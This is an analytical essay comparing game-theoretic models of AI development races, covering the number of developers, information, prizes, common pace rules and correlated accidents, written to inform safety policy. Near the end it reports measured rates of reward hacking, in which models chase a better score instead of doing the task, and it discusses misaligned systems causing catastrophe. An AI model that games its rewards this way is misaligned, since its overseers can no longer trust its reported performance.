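**When each team knows only its own capability**, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. At e = 1 this is x / n. Stronger teams choose more safety because they have less need to take risks.

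**Every team knows every capability.** The outcome now depends on the top two teams, whose capabilities differ by Δ (delta). To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It would get slightly less than s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

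Armstrong and colleagues plot the average risk for two and five teams as curves. At e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

At µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster whatever the teams know. The risks are lower if enmity falls to 0.5, but they still rise with the number of teams, for example from 23 percent with two teams to 45 percent with five under full information.

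The first few rivals add most of the risk. When teams know nothing, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero with two teams, 33 percent with three, 60 percent with five and 80 percent with ten. Going from three teams to two would remove the whole risk, but going from ten to nine would lower it by only about two percentage points. A government that bought out the smallest of ten developers might therefore reduce the risk very little.

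### When extra teams do not raise the risk

In the no-information case, every team takes full precautions as long as µ is at least en, so adding teams within that limit makes no difference to safety. For example, at µ = 10, five teams are as safe as two.

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 1, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3. This exception to the racing argument is small, because by then the risk with two teams is already below 3 percent.

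Under full information, extra teams increase the danger on average because they tend to bring the top two closer together. The expected lead is µ / (n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so at µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But once the lead is known, the number of teams has no further effect on the risk.

Imagine five teams with capabilities of 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity of 1. The top team leads by 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent. Closing the three weakest teams would leave the risk unchanged. If the top two merged instead, and the merged team were no more capable than the better of them, its lead would be 0.7 and the risk would fall to 30 percent. In this version of the model, a regulator should focus on the gap between the top two teams and can ignore the weaker ones. This matters today because the leading developers are so closely matched.

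### Does information make a race more dangerous?

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent when each team learns its own capability, and to 42 percent when it learns its rival's too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. A leader that knows its rival is just behind must give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether a little less safety would change the result.

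Critics attribute much of this to the rule that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, argues that when two developers are level, an infinitesimal cut in safety turns a possible loser into a certain winner, so a developer always makes the cut. In reality, luck also affects who wins, so a slight cut in safety makes a developer only slightly more likely to win. Ignorance similarly makes the chance of winning change gradually in the model, which would explain why ignorance looks so safe there.

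*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) tested this criticism by varying the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. With a standard logistic formula, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 73 percent at 10 and 99 percent at 50. Armstrong and colleagues' rule corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

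Emery and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. Rivals cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close, and take more care when they discover that they are far apart. When luck matters more, the extra care outweighs the corner-cutting, and openness makes the race safer.

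The criticism weakens the result about the number of teams less. When teams know nothing, a small advantage already changes a team's expected chance of winning only slightly, yet five teams are still far more dangerous than two at µ = 2. This is because a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose from its own carelessness, which holds even if a tiny advantage isn't decisive.

Another important simplification is that each team chooses its safety level only once. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that a real developer's investment in safety may change radically over time. The model also treats the losers' systems as harmless. Emery and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, because each side can leave part of the work of preventing it to the other.

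### Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model

Armstrong and colleagues give teams a fixed capability and ask how much safety they sacrifice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has firms divide scarce resources, which could be chips or researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

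Their main result is that fragmentation, the division of the same total resources among more firms, brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to end in catastrophe. Each firm in a fragmented industry devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and has less left for safety.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so if others are racing, the firm may as well join and hope to win.

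As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Suppose also that competition raises the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent with two firms to 45 percent with four and 60 percent with eight. The expected value of winning is then 40 with two firms, 10 with four and −20 with eight. The critical number of firms, where this value reaches zero, is between four and eight.

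With eight firms, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −60, because it faces the same 60 percent chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore prefers to win, even though the winner can expect −20. A lone firm facing the same risk would stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion using the mathematics of valuing investments, and calls the conditions in which firms rush into a losing project the "suicide region".

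The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms put part of the extra resources into safety, but raises that risk if there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments might first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

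To use this advice, a government would have to know whether its industry has more or fewer companies than the critical number. That depends partly on what companies privately believe about the value of AGI and the chance of disaster, and their public statements may not accurately reflect those beliefs.

### What stays fixed when a firm joins

"One more developer" can mean two different things. An existing company might split, dividing the same chips and researchers among more companies, or a newcomer might arrive with its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about fragmentation is about dividing a fixed pool, so it fits a split better than an arrival.

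In the table below, three firms spend 60 percent of their resources on speed and ten firms spend 80 percent. All the figures are invented.

| Industry | Resources per firm | Total spent on speed | Total spent on safety | Safety spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 40 | 72 | 48 | 16 |
| Ten firms share the same pool | 12 | 96 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Ten firms, each with its own 40 | 40 | 320 | 80 | 8 |

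If each firm's system is only as safe as that firm's own work makes it, having ten firms is worse whether newcomers bring new resources or all ten divide the original pool, though dividing the pool is much worse. If firms publish all their safety research, the total amount matters more. That total halves when ten firms divide the pool but rises from 48 to 80 when newcomers bring new resources. Even then, safety researchers might not keep up, because spending on speed has more than quadrupled.

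The fixed-pool result is better evidence for merging existing companies than for keeping new ones out, because a merger combines existing resources while a newcomer may bring new money. In the short run, however, the difference may be small. If chipmakers can't increase their output of advanced chips this year, even a well-funded newcomer must take chips that other developers would have bought. Over several years, its money might pay for new factories.

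Armstrong and colleagues assume the opposite without drawing attention to it. In their model, each additional team gets its own random capability, and the existing teams lose nothing. Extra teams can therefore lower the risk when capabilities are private, because five draws are more likely than two to produce a strong winner. Splitting one strong team into several weaker ones would not have this benefit.

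The effect of adding a lab also depends on which measure of danger is held fixed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an added lab makes the others race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, but labs may slow down if each newcomer adds its own hazard. The number of labs alone doesn't always decide whether there is a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same two firms can either pause or race.

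Who joins the race also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve the outcome, even though it would add another developer, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

### A race to the top

Anthropic has popularised a more hopeful account of competition, which it calls a "race to the top". In this account, a developer shows that it can be both safe and successful, customers come to expect the same from other developers, and those rivals have to copy it.

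*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition sometimes pushes companies to improve safety. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly, and once it has a fix, its competitors need one too. Consumers may also reward restraint on principle. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it stood up to the Pentagon, but it also quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark as saying that all the labs succumb to their incentives.

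This reply works best when customers can see that one product is safer and would be harmed themselves by a less safe one. A law firm will notice if a chatbot invents court cases, and if there are ten developers, it can try nine others. More rivals could well mean more safety of this kind.

Pressure from customers works much less well when the victims are strangers. Most customers lose nothing if a model would help a terrorist design a virus, and some may prefer such a model because it refuses fewer of their requests. Customers also can't easily tell whether a company tested for loss of control. A company that spends heavily on such precautions therefore bears a cost that its competitors can avoid without their customers noticing.

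Competitive pressure to be safer also may not make every relevant developer safe enough, which *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls the adoption problem. Some developers can take much longer than others to adopt safety practices. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The post concludes that competition should be combined with a legal minimum for safety.

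Restraint can spread without help from customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they are under less pressure. But rivals have little reason to trust that commitment if the firm can abandon its safety policy whenever it falls behind.

### Ord's argument against very low safety

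In the unpublished note *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a reply that doesn't depend on customers. He argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because a developer that cuts safety too much either causes a disaster or loses to a rival anyway. The note's abstract gives this conclusion without the reasoning behind it, but Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how such an argument could work.

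In the no-information case, the gain from trimming safety is es / µ. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI will probably cause a disaster. When safety is close to zero, winning is worth almost nothing, so a team would do better to restore some precautions. Safety settles at µ / (en), which is above zero whenever capability matters at all.

A safety level above zero may still be very low. With µ = 2 and e = 1, ten teams settle at a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. In this model, Ord's conclusion holds if capability matters much more than cutting corners, if there are few teams, or if teams don't much mind losing to one another. It fails if teams see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as catastrophe and a little recklessness greatly improves their chance of winning.

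Ord's argument can also fail when everyone knows that the leaders are nearly level. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.02 chooses a safety level of 0.02, because the runner-up would overtake it at any higher level. Since a small cut in safety can decide the winner, developers are still tempted to cut even when little safety remains. Ord's argument is therefore stronger if luck plays a large part in deciding who wins.

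The 2018 post on incentive gradients gives a rule for two developers that makes the choice easier to see. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if:

relative fall in its chance of a safe result ÷ relative rise in its chance of winning < relative loss if the rival wins

Suppose a cut to safety lowers a developer's chance of a safe result by 10 percent, from 0.90 to 0.81, and raises its chance of winning by 20 percent, from 0.50 to 0.60. The ratio of the first change to the second is 0.5, which the developer can compare with the share of value it would lose if its rival won instead. If the rival's win would be worth 70 percent as much to the developer as its own, that loss is 0.3 and the developer should not make the cut. If the rival's win would be worth 20 percent as much, the loss is 0.8 and the developer should make it. A reckless rival makes the loss larger, so one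 developer's carelessness can give another a reason to be careless too.

Ord adds that all the parties have better options than a dangerous race, such as choosing at random who drops out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams that know nothing face a 60 percent chance of disaster at µ = 2 and e = 1, so each team's expected payoff is 0.4 / 5, or 0.08. If they drew lots and the winner built the AI alone with full precautions, each team's expected payoff would be 1/5, or 0.20, so all five would prefer the lottery.

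Even if a lottery would be better for every team, the teams could still end up in a bad equilibrium, as the players do in the prisoner's dilemma. After the draw, each of the four losing teams could re-enter the race against a winner that has slowed down to be safe, so the lottery works only if somebody can stop them. Under Ord's other suggestion, an enforceable agreement to publish safety research, the teams would give up less because they could all keep competing. But the agreement would still be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell what a company has chosen not to publish.

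## The number of developers compared with prizes, information and common rules

A government could slow a race by cutting the number of developers, but it could also reduce the reward for arriving first, make developers reveal their progress, or hold them all to the same pace. Gan compares several of these options in one model, in a single preprint from November 2026. The model's inputs are assumed rather than measured, so its percentages are useful for comparing policies within the model but are not forecasts.

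### The price of one more month

Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period three developers, each with its own system, divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, and each developer chooses how much goes to capability research. In the baseline, all three choose 50 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan assumed the 50 percent and took the other two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

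Delay helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning, and what they learn makes every later system safer. One year of their work cuts the danger at each later stage by nearly two thirds. Delay also keeps already dangerous systems in use for longer, but with the baseline numbers the benefit outweighs this harm.

The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The "value of a month" is how much H would fall if every developer took one month longer. A value of 8.25 percent means that H falls by 0.0825, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

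A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month reaches a certain hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers. The discount rate, r, is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves a developer's chance of winning the market. π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. That value of π would be right if each developer were worth $1 trillion, win or lose, and the winner got $3 trillion more.

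Consider one of the three developers. Arriving a month earlier brings its payoff forward, which is worth 0.25 percent to it. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent. Slowing down by a month would therefore cost it 2.75 percent. But if it slows alone, only its own third of the danger falls, so the value of a month has to be three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, before the developer will wait. The hurdle has three parts:

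- **Discounting, 0.25 percent.** Any developer prefers its money sooner, even without rivals.
- **The hazard externality, 0.5 percent.** A developer's caution also protects its rivals, but it ignores that benefit.
- **The contest, 7.5 percent.** A month's delay gives rivals a better chance of the prize.

Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so none falls behind the others. This reduces the whole danger instead of a third of it. Discounting is the only remaining reason not to slow down, so the hurdle drops to 0.25 percent, 33 times lower.

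The 7.5 percent attributed to commercial prizes is a remainder rather than a finding. Gan set κ at whatever value would make three developers settle on 50 percent research. A month at that pace is worth 8.25 percent. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 of that, and the rest is attributed to the contest. If developers actually hurry for some other reason, such as national rivalry or confidence that their systems are safe, its effect would still be included in the contest's share.

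### Fewer developers, smaller prizes or a common pace

The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time from the baseline. The takeoff lengths for the higher safety share and for one developer's restraint are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (three racing developers) | 75% | 18 months |
| Two developers | 53% | 28 months |
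| Four or five developers | 81% | 15 months |
| A head start counts half as much | 49% | 29 months |
| Every developer spends 25 percent on safety | 53.6% | 16 months |
| One developer slows to the common-rule pace | 57% | 20 months for its rivals |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 30 months |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 6% | 69 months |

The first few rivals add most of the risk, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Going from five developers to four doesn't change the risk, going from four to three lowers it by 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by 22 points. With one developer, the hurdle formula gives 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule, so a monopolist would choose the same slow pace and face the same 6 percent risk.

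The flat part of the curve is less convincing than the steep part. Four developers already race to the model's limit, with 95 percent of computing power in research, 5 percent in safety and none for customers. They can do this because the model leaves out the money that customers pay along the way. A real company needs that money, so it would probably stop well short of the limit, and a fifth rival might still push it closer to the limit.

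Halving the advantage of a head start (κ) reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers. Halving the prize's share of final value (π) has the same effect, because the two are multiplied together. Rules that let customers switch easily to a later, better AI model would lower κ, and a tax on the winner's extra profits would lower π, both without a merger. But the theoretical model doesn't include the political effort each change would take, and halving the prize might be much harder than blocking a company, or much easier.

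The effects of the contest and the number of developers are also hard to separate. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers are first made to count the whole danger of their own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two effects multiply because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed. Gan averages the two orders to get 65 percent, but no single percentage describes the contest's importance.

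The 6 percent risk under a common rule deserves some caution, because reaching it would require developers to put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research and let the takeoff last almost six years. That is close to a pause, and the model has no foreign rival that might carry on. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, not much better than the 53 percent with two racing developers. Most of the advantage of a common rule over a smaller industry therefore depends on how long the rule can last.

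### One developer's restraint

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three adopts the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what it would be if all three kept to that pace. The rivals slow down because each now has a better chance of winning the prize, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe and proportionally less to gain from hurrying.

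Rivals might also speed up when one developer slows down. According to Gan's formula, they respond to slight restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a developer's ordinary value, where N is the number of developers. That multiple is zero for two developers, 3 for three and 15 for five. The baseline prize is worth exactly 3 times a developer's ordinary value, so two developers would reinforce each other's caution and three would hardly react. With five, rivals would speed up if they weren't already at the limit. A company that hopes to lead by example therefore has a better chance of being followed in a small industry, which is a less familiar reason to care about the number of developers.

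More safety work has a similar problem. When every developer must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule on pace, the same share would bring it to 4.1 percent. Better safety methods also lead developers to speed up. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the risk would be 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but the faster pace brings it to 66 percent. Safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord, could therefore help without ending the race.

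### When the danger is smaller, or grows with each developer

Many people would consider a 75 percent chance of catastrophe far too high, and Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance, the figure a group of forecasters gave for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A common rule then brings the risk down to 3.8 percent, so it lowers the risk by at most 21 points instead of 69. The hurdle for a racing developer is 1.7 percent a month, only about seven times the hurdle under the rule. The contest also matters less. Removing it closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

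If the danger from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent, the model stops working as intended, because discounting and the externality alone would make developers race faster than the assumed pace, and no value of κ can correct for that. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and would presumably be higher if they did. But someone who accepts them can't use this model to decide whether the prize or the number of developers matters more.

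The baseline also assumes that another developer doesn't add danger by itself. If three developers and five developers move at the same pace, the total hazard is the same, and each of the five has a smaller share of it. This isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is an odd way to describe five separate systems that could each go wrong. In another version, every developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard. Gan's formula for that version gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each developer after the third reduces everyone's expected winnings enough to make the race slightly less intense.

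Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case that Gan calculated, up to five. If five developers each kept to the pace that three would choose, the cumulative hazard would be five thirds as large, and the chance of catastrophe would be 90 percent instead of 75. The five actually slow down a little, so the chance is somewhat below 90 percent. An additional developer can therefore raise total risk even if it makes every developer more careful, because there are more systems that could cause a catastrophe.

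### Publishing everything

Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable, each slows to the pace that a common rule would set, however many developers there are. A discovery by one moves all of them forward equally, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. A developer that speeds up its research also speeds up all the others, so it has to consider the danger from every system, which removes the hazard externality.

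Sharing findings removes the race only if publication is complete and immediate. If findings come out three months late, the discoverer has a three-month head start and part of the race returns. The same happens if companies keep their best ideas private, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. The model also leaves out foreign developers and people who might misuse the findings, all of whom could read what was published. Openness this complete would need very strict enforcement, and it might be simpler to enforce a limit on the pace of development. Still, the result shows that, in the model, the race can be removed without reducing the number of developers.

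### Two firms that may race or wait

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep to it. Real companies watch one another, and a company might slow down because it expects its rival to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed of development is 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

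Pacing here means developing exactly as fast as safety improves. Whether the firms do this depends on the hazard, λ (lambda, which earlier stood for a shadow price), and on two features of the market. These are how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, α (alpha), and how much its rival's progress lowers them, β (beta).

| Hazard | What two firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
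| λ between the two limits | They may race or pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They pace, and permanent racing is no longer stable |

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race because the extra profit from faster progress is worth the risk even when both take it. At 1.2, a leading firm would slow down even if its rival never did. At 0.8, both would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to follow. A firm that waits for a rival that always races gains a short period of safety and loses its lead.

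The distance between the limits is (1 − g)β, so the uncertain middle region exists only because one firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g rises to 0.75, the limits become 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.8 would no longer get stuck in a race. More patient firms also find it easier to pace if the danger grows as the race goes on. But safety research can't always end the race by itself. When danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

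The model always has two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. It does show that two firms can either restrain themselves voluntarily or race. Predicting which they will do requires knowing the hazard, the market and what each firm expects of the other.

### Knowing what a rival has built

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between development and deployment. A firm that secretly stops pacing can build up a lead of 1 − g for each unit of time before its rival notices. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead.

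In the middle region, firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Above the upper limit the lag doesn't matter, because firms are frightened enough to pace regardless of what they suspect their rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

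If the companies have no understanding that they will wait for one another, however, more information may not help. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is likely to decide the winner. They explain that this is probably the case in a race to improve an existing technology, because the rivals know how to turn resources into progress, while a race to invent something new depends more on luck. Frontier AI has elements of both, since companies scale up familiar methods while searching for new ones.

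Secrecy can also start an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A company that overestimates its rivals could make the same mistake. In a plain-language summary of the research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that openness seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs.

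If the loser's system can also cause harm, competitors are somewhat less tempted to rely on a rival's precautions, because a weak competitor's own precautions matter even if it loses. The race still becomes more dangerous, so they recommend that policymakers then pay more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

The two papers are broadly consistent. Information about rivals makes an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but without an agreement it can encourage either caution or recklessness. A government that only forced companies to reveal their progress would risk encouraging recklessness, which it could avoid by setting a common pace first.

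### An experiment on falling behind

Almost everything so far comes from theory. One direct test with human players is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which recruited 471 people online. After dropouts and failed comprehension tests, the main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

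In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the rounds paid. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had never chosen safe development, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

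The experimenters had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later. The difference between the 10 percent group and the others was small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation.

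The results on rivalry come from analyses that the experimenters hadn't planned in advance. Players seemed to copy each other. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high in a simple statistical model and about 1.8 times as high in a fuller one. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the ratio was only 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may reflect reckless players who happened to be paired.

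The effect in the experiment's title is weaker still. In the fullest model, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and applied only when both players had chosen safety in the previous round. The effect was no longer significant when the model left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In the simplest model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. These results do not prove that companies cut corners when they fall behind.

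The setback in the game also harmed only the winner, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone, and every race had two players. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness can spread from one competitor to another than that a larger industry would be more reckless.

### More developers make agreement harder

Prizes, hazards and information can matter as much as the number of developers, but the number also affects whether developers can agree to slow down. A simple repeated game that economists use to study price-fixing shows how. N companies share a market worth 1 in each period. If they all keep an agreement, each gets 1/N per period. A company that cheats takes the whole market for one period, then earns nothing because the agreement collapses.

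The discount factor, δ (delta), is how much a company values the next period compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/N) / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1. The agreement holds if:

(1/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Each additional company makes everyone's share of the agreement smaller but leaves the reward for cheating the same, so the companies have to care more about the future for the agreement to hold. The last column of the table gives the longest time that cheating could go unnoticed without destroying the agreement, if the companies value next year at 80 percent of this year.

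| Companies | Lowest discount factor | Longest time to detect a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 year |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6 months |

Ten companies can keep an agreement that two could keep if somebody catches cheats about six times as quickly. Better monitoring can therefore partly make up for having more companies. But monitoring also takes more work as the industry grows. If companies inspect one another, three companies form three pairs and ten form 45. A single inspector for all of them would avoid most of that extra work.

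The game probably exaggerates the initial gain from cheating. A developer that secretly resumed training wouldn't take every customer from its rivals within weeks. If one of three companies cheated and took 55 percent of the market for one period instead of all of it, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation would fall from 0.67 to 0.39.

But the game also assumes that the other companies can punish a cheat afterwards. If a few months of secret work could win a permanent lead, they would have no chance to do so, and patience could not sustain the agreement, whether there were ten companies or two. The number of developers therefore matters most to a voluntary agreement when leads are temporary. People who believe that the first company to build AGI will stay ahead for good have less reason to expect voluntary restraint, even in a very small industry.

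A legal rule doesn't depend on patience in the same way, because a regulator can punish a cheat directly, though it still has to detect the cheating. In Gan's model, a developer under a common rule would gain by speeding up secretly, because a head start is no less valuable when everyone else complies. Companies that agree on a common pace may also breach competition law. Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Ten developers under a regulator that can inspect and stop any of them could be slower and safer than two that have only promised each other to wait.

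## Accidents: more attempts, shared causes and separate decisions

Developers that feel no pressure to hurry still make mistakes, and ten of them will probably make more than two. How much more dangerous ten would be depends on whether their mistakes share a cause, and on whether one developer can go ahead with something that all the others consider too dangerous.

### Draws from an urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

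A reply to Forethought's note on merging Western AGI projects applies this picture to AI. Each project that builds a very capable system draws a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned systems. One misaligned system could be enough for a catastrophe, so more projects mean more danger even if none of them races. The reply also assumes that a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent. Killing or threatening people is easier than protecting all of them, so an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one might not help much.

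Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.96⁵, or 81.5 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is 18.5 percent. With ten developers, that chance would be 33.5 percent.

Now suppose that only one thing can go wrong, such as a hidden flaw in a training method that all five use. Either all five fail or none does, so the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent, the same as with a lone developer. If the shared flaw accounts for half of each developer's risk, there is a 2 percent chance that all five fail together. Each developer also has a 2.04 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, which keeps its total risk at 4 percent. The chance of at least one failure is then:

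1 − 0.98 × 0.9796⁵ = 11.6 percent

The average number of failures is 0.2 in all three cases. Correlation makes a disaster less likely, but when one happens, more developers fail at once.

Each time a developer trains a more capable system, it creates another chance of an accident. OpenAI did this several times between August 2025 and April 2026, so there can be more chances of an accident than there are developers. Merging five developers would reduce the risk only if the merged project trained fewer new systems than the five would have trained separately, or took more care over each.

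Spacing out the attempts also helps. If five developers build their systems one after another, and each learns enough from the last to halve the risk, their risks are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 percent. The combined risk is 7.6 percent, compared with 18.5 percent if each developer's risk stayed at 4 percent. The director of a single project could make teams wait for one another, but separate companies would need an agreement or a common rule.

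Real developers are unlikely to be equally dangerous. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model seeks a better score instead of doing the task it was given. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

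Cheating on a task is far from a catastrophe, but differences this large suggest that it matters which developer leaves the industry. If four developers each have a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 16 percent risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 19.3 percent, assuming failures are independent. Closing one of the four lower-risk developers reduces that chance to 18.5 percent, while closing the fifth reduces it to 3.9 percent.

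### What developers have in common

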